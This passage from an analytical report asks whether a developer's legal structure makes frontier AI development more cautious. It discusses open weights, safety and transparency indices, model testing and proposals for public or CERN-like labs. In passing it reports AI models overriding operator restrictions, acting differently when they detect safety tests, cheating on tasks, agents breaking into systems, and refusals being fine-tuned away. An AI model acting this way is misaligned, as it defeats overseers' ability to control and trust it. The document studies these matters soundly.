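Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, found a similar mixture in the newer V4.1. The model was considerably safer than earlier ones but sometimes put finishing a task ahead of its operators' restrictions, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Riley (2026) reported in *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster* that DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash in September and updated it in October. There is no public sign that DeepSeek held back any of its 2026 models over safety,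 or chose not to build something because it was too dangerous.

### Are open weights a form of caution?

Nearly all these developers publish their models' parameters, so it matters a lot whether publishing them makes AI safer. Supporters of publishing argue that outsiders can't properly check a system that its owner controls. A company can limit which tests outsiders run on a closed model, or stop cooperating with them. Researchers who download the parameters don't need permission, and can study the model's internal activity as well as its answers. LawZero did this with Llama, Olmo and Qwen models in the experiment described earlier.

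This matters more as models learn to recognise tests. A study from Fudan University in Shanghai, described by dnoticias.pt, found that several leading Chinese and Western models could detect when researchers were testing their safety. Such a model might behave well only during the test. Researchers can also check by looking inside the model, although nobody can yet read a large model's intentions reliably.

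In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he thinks that leaving a few companies in charge is also dangerous. He writes that "safety is error correction" and argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge mistakes. He therefore wants a well-funded research commons where scientists can work on the strongest models without joining a private laboratory.

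Aviation authorities can ground every plane of a faulty type until it is repaired, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has been published and thousands of people have copied it. If Concordia AI had discovered in November that V4 Pro could help someone start an epidemic, DeepSeek could have corrected the version on its own servers, but the August parameters would have stayed in circulation.

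Users can also remove most safeguards from a downloaded model. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, but this leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Users can largely remove the refusals by training the model a little more on examples in which it complies. Separate filters that check requests and answers are even easier to remove, because users can choose not to run them. V4 Pro's evaluators warned that malicious users with enough technical skill could get around the safeguards responsible for its improvement.

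One of the nonprofits, EleutherAI, has worked on a partial solution. In 2025 it and Britain's AI Security Institute trained models of about 7 billion parameters after removing text about dangerous biology from the training data. On other subjects, the models performed about as well as models trained on unfiltered data. Another 10,000 steps of training on the dangerous material taught them little of it, though far fewer steps are enough to remove a model's ordinary refusals. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt. The method would also be much harder to apply to hacking, because attackers and ordinary programmers need mostly the same knowledge.

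Open releases also limit how much time other developers can gain by withholding a dangerous model. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, those organisations gained time to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. If open models' average lag of about four months applied to hacking, the organisations had until about August. They may well have had longer, because open models can match closed ones on general tests and still be worse at a specialised skill.

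The case for publishing is strong for models like Olmo and Apertus, which help safety researchers a great deal and criminals very little. It is much weaker for a model that could cause a disaster, because one misuse could outweigh years of better research. A developer could keep much of the scientific benefit by giving vetted researchers access to the parameters on secure computers, then publishing them once defenders had caught up. Konwinski says he doesn't want openness at all costs, so he might accept such a delay, but Liang has promised investors that DeepSeek will continue developing open-source technology.

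### The missing combination

None of these developers combines frontier capability, freedom from the pressures of profit and racing, and demonstrated caution. DeepSeek comes closest on capability, but it now faces both pressures, and the best evidence of its caution is a test published after release. SSI may be cautious, but outsiders can't tell. EleutherAI, Ai2 and the Swiss universities have no owners and, like LawZero, are largely free of the race, but they have never had a model dangerous enough to force a difficult choice.

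## Do AI safety records differ by type of organisation?

The broadest recent comparison of AI developers' safety practices ranks two public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI, above seven ordinary companies. Legal form could explain this ranking, but other differences between the companies explain it about as well. The comparison leaves out charities and public laboratories. Rankings of openness include them, and a nonprofit comes first, but a developer can be open about a model without being careful with it.

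### Nine companies and 37 indicators

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card on leading developers. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from what the companies had published, and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

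The institute turned the letter grades into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six area scores.

| Company | Legal form | Owner's country | Answered the survey | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | United States | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit | United States | Yes | 2.28 |
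| Google DeepMind | Division of an ordinary company | United States | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Ordinary company | United States | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Ordinary company | China | Yes | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Division of an ordinary company | China | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Ordinary company owned by SpaceX | United States | No | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | China | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Ordinary company | France | No | 0.33 |

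No developer, including the leaders, got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI business, used to belong in the same legal group as Anthropic and OpenAI. It started in March 2023 as an ordinary Nevada company and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation, a month later. It quietly gave up that status in May 2024. The institute reports that xAI nevertheless described itself as a benefit corporation in its lawsuit against OpenAI, most recently in May 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026. The first edition of the index came out in November 2024, after xAI had dropped the form, so there are no earlier scores to compare.

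### Two companies against seven

The two public benefit corporations scored 2.66 and 2.28, an average of 2.47. The other seven scores average 0.93. If legal form had nothing to do with the scores, these two companies would take the top two places by chance only once in 36 times, which would be statistically significant in a simple test.

But the test assumes that the companies are otherwise interchangeable, and they aren't. Dividing the same nine companies in two other ways also produces large gaps.

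| How the companies are divided | Average of the first group | Average of the second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporations and ordinary companies | 2.47 | 0.93 | 1.54 |
| Answered the survey and didn't answer | 1.83 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| American-owned and others | 1.78 | 0.64 | 1.15 |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, which would happen by chance once in 126 times. On this test, answering the survey looks even more important than legal form. Answering probably helps a little, because it gives the experts more evidence and one of the indicators is whether the company took part. Companies that care about safety may also be more willing to answer.

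A developer's country affects its score partly because of what the index counts. Chinese developers may make fewer public promises because regulators already tell them much of what to do. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese rules to reduce this bias, but the summary can't have removed it entirely. The index also counts open-weight releases as access for outside researchers at four companies, and these are the same four that have no American owners. The effect of country therefore can't be separated from the effect of open release using these scores.

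Comparing only American-owned companies reduces the gap between legal forms to 1.14. The three ordinary companies in that group range from 0.65 to 2.01, a wider spread than the gap between legal forms. OpenAI is closer to Google DeepMind than to Anthropic.

Money may explain some of the remaining difference, since testing models and writing policies takes staff. It can't explain all of it, because SpaceX's purchase valued xAI at about $250 billion and xAI still failed. More likely, founders who worry about safety both choose an unusual legal form and run a more careful company. In that case, giving Meta the same legal form might change very little. The two leaders also aren't independent examples, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and presumably brought some of its habits.

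The index also gives companies some credit directly for their legal form, because one indicator in its governance area is whether a company's structure puts safety ahead of profit. This doesn't seem to matter much, since averaging the published letter grades without that area still leaves a gap of about 1.5.

A company's score can also change a lot while its legal form stays the same. DeepSeek fell from 1.02 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) to 0.47 in the later edition, while Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32. The institute added two indicators and a new expert between the editions, so some of this movement may not reflect anything the companies did.

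The grades' biggest weakness as a measure of caution is their cut-off date. Within two months of it, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. The experts therefore couldn't take into account two of the year's best-known containment failures, both at the companies that scored best. These incidents show that a company can have good policies and good grades but poor containment. They don't reverse the ranking, because a less careful company might have had similar incidents without noticing or reporting them.

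The index's most basic limitation is that it can't show whether nonprofits are more cautious. None of the nine developers is a nonprofit without a commercial arm, and OpenAI is the only one that a nonprofit controls.

### The retreat from pause pledges

The experts' findings about pause pledges are more useful than the averages for judging whether structure matters. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The four have very different structures, from OpenAI with its nonprofit parent to Meta, a listed company controlled by its founder.

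Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies now allow for competitors' actions. The experts found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and they gave less detail about Meta. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". That puts too much blame on Anthropic, because OpenAI had loosened its framework first.

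Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the seven experts, went further. He said in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates the change, because a company can reserve the right to continue without having decided to use it, and OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety.

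Racing explains the shared retreat better than profit does, since the four companies have different owners but the same rivals. This is still weak statistical evidence, because companies watch one another's policies, which makes four retreats in the same period closer to one observation than to four. The retreat also doesn't make these four less cautious than the rest, since Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published safety framework to weaken.

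In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each offer depended on several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms they could verify. This condition is reasonable if any developer can cause a catastrophe, as in Gan's model. But the companies hadn't said what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it would end.

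The experts did find some differences that could come from how the companies are structured. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies. Meta's framework gave its board no power over releases, and it was unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, but the Foundation's committee can still halt a release, which on paper is an advantage of nonprofit control.

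### Is the index fair?

Mistral objected to being ranked last. It told Axios that the index penalises open models, because the businesses that download them can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that it's dangerous for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. In an AFP story carried by NDTV, Mistral said the framework didn't suit how it develops models.

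Mistral has a point about some indicators. One measures whether a company stops users from training the safeguards out of its model, which a developer can hardly do after publishing the parameters. But Mistral could have published a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy while keeping its models open. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which also release open models, both scored more than twice as high. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral many times about the survey without getting a response.

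The institute is also a campaign group, and Axios points out that several of the experts share its concerns about catastrophic risks. On one indicator, companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a careful company could still oppose such a ban. The experts' views are less of a problem for comparing companies than for judging the whole industry, because experts who grade every company harshly can still rank them correctly. The comparison is less reliable if the experts place more trust in companies whose leaders talk about danger as the experts do.

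### Nonprofits and disclosure

The best-known index of transparency leaves out nonprofits too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including where their training data came from and how they enforce their usage policies. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though many of the indicators had changed.

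IBM, an ordinary listed company, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Anthropic and OpenAI were in a middle group with Google, Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba that averaged 36. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can demand answers that ordinary users can't. That fits the theory of contract failure, because well-informed buyers are harder to cheat. Wan and colleagues also found that companies scored much higher if they prepared their own disclosure reports, so the index partly measures the effort companies put into reporting.

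Nonprofit control doesn't seem to have kept OpenAI transparent. Among the six companies scored in all three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, OpenAI fell from second place in 2023 to fifth in 2025.

Nonprofits without a large business to protect score far higher on the openness indices that include them. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, gave Ai2's Olmo models 89, the highest score when its Openness Index launched, and gave Nvidia's Nemotron models 67. The European Open Source AI Index, which also covers Apertus and BigScience's BLOOM, describes Olmo as much more open than Meta's Llama, for which Meta released little besides the parameters. These rankings support the idea that seeking profit makes developers more secretive, though Nvidia may have a business reason to be open, since people need chips to run the models it gives away.

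This doesn't mean that Ai2 is more cautious than Anthropic. Many of the transparency indicators, such as water use and payments for licensed data, have little to do with catastrophic risk. Another gives a point for publishing a model's parameters, even though the developer then can't withdraw the model if it is dangerous. A careful developer might also have good reasons to keep some information secret, such as the details of a successful hacking test or its defences against theft.

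Disclosure helps outsiders judge how cautious a developer is. The transparency index covers outside testing before release, danger thresholds and reports of misuse. But a developer could describe all three honestly and still release a model that it should have held back.

### How the models behave

A third approach is to test the models themselves. Gray Swan's researchers run 17 sets of tests on new models and publish the results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One set measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

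This resembles the safety index's ranking, but other results don't. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. High marks for openness evidently don't guarantee resistance to attack, although Artificial Analysis gave those marks to earlier Nemotron models.

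Models from the same company also differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A study that tests one model per company could therefore get very different results depending on which models are included.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. But its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Gray Swan developed 12 of its new tests with Nvidia. OpenAI did very well and Nvidia did badly, so the results show no simple pattern of favouritism. It would still be better if a body without ties to any developer repeated the tests. Good results may also come from skilled engineers rather than from a willingness to delay a product.

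### How to isolate the effect of structure

Researchers can't randomly assign legal forms to frontier developers, and to compare them without random assignment, they would need far more developers than exist. If scores varied within each group as much as they did in July 2026, researchers would need about 20 developers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a point. To detect a difference of 10%, which is typical in the nursing-home studies, they would need nearly 300 of each.

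Following the same developers over time would be more practical. Researchers could study developers whose ownership has changed, using the difference-in-differences method that Hausman applied to nuclear reactors. Possible cases are OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, DeepSeek's first outside investment in June 2026 and Anthropic's share sale that November. All three companies' models were improving quickly at the time, so the comparison group would need developers with similarly capable models. The companies also chose when to make these changes, perhaps because they already planned to expand faster.

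Such a study should measure decisions rather than policies. Each time a developer's model first showed a particular dangerous ability, researchers could record how many people tested the model and for how long, who received access, and whether the developer delayed its release. Experts could grade these records without seeing the developer's name or legal form. Much of the information is confidential, so a regulator would probably have to collect it.

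Separating profit from racing would be easier in an experiment with people. Researchers could give experienced managers and directors the same worrying test results and ask whether they would release the model. They would tell a random half that they had a duty to shareholders and the other half that they had a duty only to a charitable purpose. Within each half, they would tell some that a rival was about to release a similar model and others that no rival was close. Comparing the four groups would show how much each pressure matters, and whether a charitable duty still makes people more careful when a rival is about to release. A few hundred participants could be enough to detect a moderate effect, but they wouldn't have fortunes or careers at stake, as OpenAI's employees did when the board dismissed Altman.

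## Could governments run a more cautious frontier lab?

A lab funded by governments would have no private shareholders, and if it absorbed its rivals, it would have no one left to race. No group of governments has built one at the frontier, so the only evidence of how cautious it would likely be comes from plans and other public projects. The most detailed plans would reduce the pressure for profit but not remove it. They would do less to reduce racing, because one plan would add a competitor and another would have the lab try to stay ahead of China.

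### One name for very different plans

Many of these plans use CERN's name. *CERN for AI*, published in the newsletter machinocene, quotes a researcher who looked "with envy" at CERN's thousands of scientists and billions of dollars. Most later proposals also use CERN as a model mainly because of its size.

The plans would affect competition in different ways. A shared institute for safety research wouldn't need to build a frontier model. Rendall and colleagues think that joint safety research might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail, and that it would make whoever first builds superintelligence more likely to know how to control it. A European laboratory would compete with the American companies, while an "Airbus for AI" would give countries outside the United States and China a public alternative.

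A single project would merge existing efforts instead of adding to them. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, favours seriously considering this option. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision*, he argues that one secure, safe and transparent project would have many benefits.

### A European competitor

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has the most detailed plan. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues wrote *CERN for AI* after Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for Europe to pool its AI resources as it had for CERN. They argued that Europe couldn't rely on foreign, profit-driven companies to make AI safe. Europe also lacked the computers to do the work itself. The European Union's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of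 2024.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a detailed plan. The founding members would be European Union countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. By Epoch AI's estimate of building costs, the whole budget would pay for roughly one large data centre.

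At least a quarter of the laboratory's computing and staff budget would go to basic research, such as working out what happens inside AI models. Without this minimum, Petropoulos and colleagues expect spending to shift towards work that produces quick results. Most programmes would work with universities and companies across Europe, but teams working on dangerous capabilities would stay in-house, with very little outside collaboration.

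Each country would have one representative on the governing board, which would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions to scale up or release models. A country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had paid, and major decisions would need a supermajority. Two boards of independent experts would advise the governments. One would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and publish some of the results. The other would help write a safety framework and check that staff followed it. The blueprint recommends building on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but all three companies have since weakened theirs.

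The supermajority rule could make the laboratory slow to start a large training run and also slow to stop one. If major decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, members with slightly more than a third could block a larger run. But if a danger appeared during a run and the board treated stopping as a major decision, a minority of the same size could keep it going. The blueprint doesn't explicitly give anyone the power to halt a run. The executive director could presumably do it, but might be reluctant to admit that an expensive project had gone wrong.

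### An Airbus for AI

Airbus began in the 1960s, when European governments decided that no single European company could compete with Boeing. Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle want to repeat the approach with AI. According to Public AI's announcement of their proposal, governments and companies in places such as Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea would run a frontier lab together. The announcement doesn't set a budget or voting rules, or name anyone who could stop a training run.

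Airbus is an encouraging example for governments that want to catch up, but less so for anyone who wants a cautious lab. It became part of a listed company in 2000, and private shareholders now own about three-quarters of that company. An Airbus for AI that followed the same path would end up with the kind of owners its supporters want to avoid.

Airbus also put pressure on Boeing. In 2011 Boeing responded to a more efficient Airbus model, the A320neo, by updating its old 737 instead of designing a new plane. Two of the updated planes, called the 737 MAX, crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that competition with the A320neo had pushed Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Flying still became much safer over the decades the two companies competed, so a public challenger doesn't have to make an industry reckless.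 But regulators could ground both companies' planes, and AI developers mostly face no regulator with similar power.

### An American-led project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) considers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies. The partners would start with a pilot, in which they would buy the next generation of AI chips in advance and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would pay for a larger cluster every year or two. Chipmakers would eventually sell their best chips to the project first, or only to the project. Private developers could then join the project, build on its models or train smaller ones, so no government would have to ban them from training frontier models.

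Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier training run might take 10^29 operations, a thousand times California's threshold for a frontier model. The data centre would need about five gigawatts of power and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Spending on that scale is a strong reason to share costs, but it would also make the project very hard to cancel.

Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter to CERN as a model because AI, unlike particle physics, has many military uses. The United States developed the F-35 with allies, and those that paid more got more access. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

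| | European laboratory | Airbus for AI | American-led project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | European Union countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada and other close partners | Countries outside the United States and China | The United States, allied democracies and companies |
| Funding | €30 billion to €35 billion over three years | Public and private, amount not set | Shared, eventually hundreds of billions of dollars |
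| Computing | One to five centres in member countries | Not set | A large cluster in the United States, expanded in stages |
| Security | Dangerous work stays in-house | Not set | American national security agencies |
| Voting | Partly weighted by contribution | Not set | The American government decides after consulting the others |
| Who could stop a training run | Probably the managers, with no explicit rule | Not set | The American government |

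Allies could complain or leave. They would have some leverage, because the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. But an ally that left during a dangerous training run couldn't stop it, because the computers would be in the United States.

Elsewhere in the paper, Belfield describes a technical solution. Chips could be designed to start a training run only after several parties had each approved it with a cryptographic key. If the project used such chips, every partner with a key would have a real veto over new runs. Allies could ask for this as a condition of joining, but the US government would have little reason to agree if it expected to make the final decisions itself.

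Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and preventing misuse. He ranks it second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and he doesn't claim they settle the debate. The safety ranking depends heavily on the assumptions that the partners would restrain one another and that the project would be far enough ahead of China to take its time.

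### Governments as owners

Public ownership would remove shareholders who could sell their stakes or demand a higher price, but the lab's owners might still have a claim on its profits. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up the European laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a legal form that can distribute profits to its members if its governing board agrees. Governments that voted for such payments would meet both parts of this report's definition of profit-driven.

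Under the blueprint, governments might profit most from the models they had the strongest reasons to withhold. The laboratory would publish low-risk models and license riskier ones to trusted companies. It would sell access to the most dangerous models, which it would keep on its own computers. Those sales could more than cover the cost of the research, leaving a surplus for members to share.

This pressure would still be weaker than at a company, because governments are funded by taxes and the officials on the board wouldn't own shares. Europe's need for economic growth might influence them more. Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory to improve European competitiveness "from day one" and to eventually be able to advance the frontier. A board that judged managers by those goals would have good reason to resist a long delay.

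In the American-led project, companies would keep a direct financial interest. Belfield thinks that nationalising them would be too expensive and that they would fight it in court, so he expects the government to let them profit from frontier AI in return for taking part willingly. The companies would no longer develop frontier AI independently, but their managers and investors would still gain from faster progress.

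The strongest argument for public ownership is that more people would have to agree before the lab did something risky. Belfield argues that allies would demand evidence before paying, so no single leader could easily order a reckless training run. This seems plausible for large decisions made in advance, but less so for failures like the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's staff missed several warnings over a few weeks. A board of ministers' representatives that received quarterly reports would have learned about those warnings too late.

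Regulators might also be more lenient with a public laboratory. The European Commission enforces the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models, and the blueprint would allow it a tie-breaking seat on the laboratory's board, so it would regulate a laboratory it helped to run. American environmental regulators have been more lenient with public facilities than with private ones even without such a conflict of interest.

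### Would states stop racing?

A state can race without a profit motive. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The United States was still fighting Japan, so its leaders had another reason to continue. Even so, the project had acquired people, factories and purposes that no longer depended on competition with Germany.

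Belfield's answer is for Western countries to get so far ahead that they don't need to race. They control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so together they could have a clear lead over China and use that lead to develop AI more safely. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this. In the model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, *e*. If *e* is 0.5 and pooling resources doubles the West's lead from 0.2 to 0.4, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

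But the merger could also change how much each side minds losing. If it convinced both sides that the winner would dominate the other, *e* might rise to 1 and safety would fall back to 0.4, leaving the West no safer after spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield is probably right that an allied project would alarm China less than a purely American one, since it would be harder to plan a surprise attack in secret with several partners. But the plan also depends on keeping the best chips away from China, which China is very unlikely to see as friendly.

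Rendall and colleagues criticise a similar argument by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to build a lead and then use part of it for safety research. They point out that his plan assumes China wouldn't attack to prevent American superintelligence. It also assumes the winner would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration is interested in doing so.

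In Gan's model, more competitors mean more risk. A European laboratory that caught up with the leaders would therefore raise the risk of catastrophe, and merging all developers into two rival blocs would lower it. A single worldwide project would have no competitors, so it would be as safe as imposing a speed limit on every developer. Gan's laboratories compete for a commercial prize, so these effects may be larger or smaller for governments. The ranking of these arrangements by risk would probably stay the same, unless the two blocs are much more hostile to each other than companies are.

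A worldwide project is also the hardest to arrange. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled the most dangerous parts of atomic energy. The United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, but the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Rendall and colleagues expect an international monopoly on advanced AI to meet some of the same obstacles. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because of the danger of espionage.

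### The dangers of a single project

Merging the leading developers would leave far fewer people in charge of the strongest AI. Belfield acknowledges this but argues that rising costs have already left only four or five companies able to compete. Going from four projects to one would still be a large step. Safety researchers who object to their company's plans can now move to a rival, and outsiders can compare one company's tests with another's. Neither would be possible with a single project. It would also give whoever controlled the American government a tool for controlling other people. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

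Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether a single Western project would reduce racing or improve security. They tentatively opposed one because it would concentrate power. In 2025, also for Forethought, William MacAskill and Hadshar suggested learning how to share control from Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Members' votes depended on how much they invested, so the United States had the largest share but still had to bargain with the others. An AI project with such rules would offer allies more than Belfield expects them to get, though they would have to pay for it.

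Belfield notes that AI companies in 2024 couldn't reliably stop organised criminals, let alone foreign governments, from stealing their models. A public project could do better by using the methods of secret military sites, where staff undergo intrusive vetting, leave their phones outside and may work in windowless rooms. These precautions would help contain dangerous systems.

They would also keep out journalists, academics and independent testers. During the Manhattan Project, the American government hid part of the spending from Congress and even the vice-president. Belfield recommends oversight by Congress and the courts, strong protection for whistleblowers and a habit of internal debate. These would help, but members of Congress can't easily question a test result they aren't allowed to see. The European plan has a smaller version of the same problem, since its most dangerous research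 would involve the fewest outsiders.

### Are slow committees an advantage?

The slowness that critics often complain about in governments is partly an advantage for AI safety. If 20 governments need three months to approve a larger training run, researchers get three more months to study the previous model. The European plan, however, is designed to avoid such delays. It would give programme directors wide freedom over money and hiring, require the board's permission for extra layers of management, and limit politicians to large strategic decisions.

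Slowness is more dangerous during an incident or when a laboratory is hiring. As evidence that a European laboratory could move quickly, Petropoulos and colleagues cite EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, which started work only ten months after the Commission proposed it. But they also cite auditors who found that EuroHPC had struggled to recruit and had only 36 staff after adding 21. A laboratory with that problem might buy its computers on time but lack the staff to secure them.

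A slow public laboratory would also tend to fall behind, and in the race experiment described earlier, people took more risks when they were behind. Ministers who had spent €30 billion might tell their laboratory to catch up. Its slowness would improve safety only if ministers let it stay slow.

### What CERN's own history shows

CERN took almost four and a half years to get from a public proposal in December 1949 to the founding countries' ratification of the agreement, according to an informal essay by Seifert that is jokingly labelled "propaganda". Four and a half years before December 2026, OpenAI hadn't yet released ChatGPT. A treaty organisation for AI that took as long to create could begin work in very different conditions from those its founders had planned for.

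Seifert gives much of the credit for CERN to Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who spent years persuading governments and scientists to support it. Seifert also argues that the United States quietly encouraged the project because a shared accelerator would strengthen Western Europe and draw its physicists away from nuclear weapons. Seifert infers some of these motives from limited reading, so they are less certain than the dates. If the account is right, CERN succeeded partly because a great power wanted other countries to work on something less dangerous, but a joint frontier AI laboratory would require great powers to share something they consider dangerous and valuable.

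CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Member governments could accept the publication rule because discovering a new particle didn't help anyone build weapons. The same rule would require an AI laboratory to publish models that could help people attack computer networks.

CERN has made at least one decision that looks cautious while it was competing with another laboratory. In September 2008, days after CERN first switched on the Large Hadron Collider, an electrical fault damaged dozens of magnets. CERN spent more than a year on repairs and then restarted the machine at half its designed energy, although an American laboratory was also trying to discover the Higgs boson. A public laboratory can therefore hold back even when it has a rival. But CERN has never had to give up a discovery to protect outsiders, and in this case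 another fault would mainly have damaged its own machine. A company that owns a nuclear reactor has the same reason to be careful, because the reactor earns money only while it runs.

### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Some critics of a joint laboratory would prefer an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Belfield describes an AI version of the IAEA alongside his proposal for a joint project. Companies would assess the risks of large training runs and tell their governments about the runs in advance. Later, they might also need a regulator's approval for each run. An international agency would check that every country enforced the rules, and countries that refused to take part would lose access to the best chips.

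Auditors could look for hidden training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be being used for an unreported run. The auditors wouldn't need to see what the chip was calculating, so companies could keep their methods secret.

For safety, this has a clear advantage over a European laboratory or an Airbus for AI, because it would restrain existing developers without adding another. An agency that sold no models would also have nothing to gain from approving a risky run. Inspectors could enforce a common speed limit without owning a data centre.

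Inspection has weaknesses too. Rendall and colleagues doubt that countries would accept the monitoring it needs. They also expect better algorithms to let people eventually build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which inspectors couldn't track. The IAEA found in 1992 that North Korea had misreported its plutonium, but it couldn't stop the country from testing a bomb in 2006. An AI agency would need powerful governments willing to act on its findings. Still, it would be easier to start with a few countries, and governments could set it up even without agreeing on a joint laboratory.

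### What governments have paid for

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he had long hoped scientists would work together on the last steps to AGI in something like a CERN for AI. He also said he would back a pause if every other company and country joined it. His remarks give some support to the idea of a worldwide project, and they suggest that the industry might not oppose one on principle, but they don't commit Google to anything until everyone else agrees.

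Governments have spent mostly on computers and research networks. The European Union supports "AI factories", which give companies and scientists access to supercomputers. Petropoulos and colleagues put the maximum for one factory at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 advanced chips at the time. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several much larger "gigafactories". These would provide computing for other organisations, including companies that want to race.

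Von der Leyen's promise of a CERN-like council led to RAISE, a pilot network for AI in science that the Commission launched in November 2025 with €107 million. That is less than 0.4% of the lowest budget in the Centre for Future Generations' plan. Canada and Germany's support for LawZero is more directly about safety, but it is also tiny by frontier standards.

In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a national programme that uses government data and supercomputers to speed up science with AI. In the order, he compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

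## Can a developer that does not race still matter?

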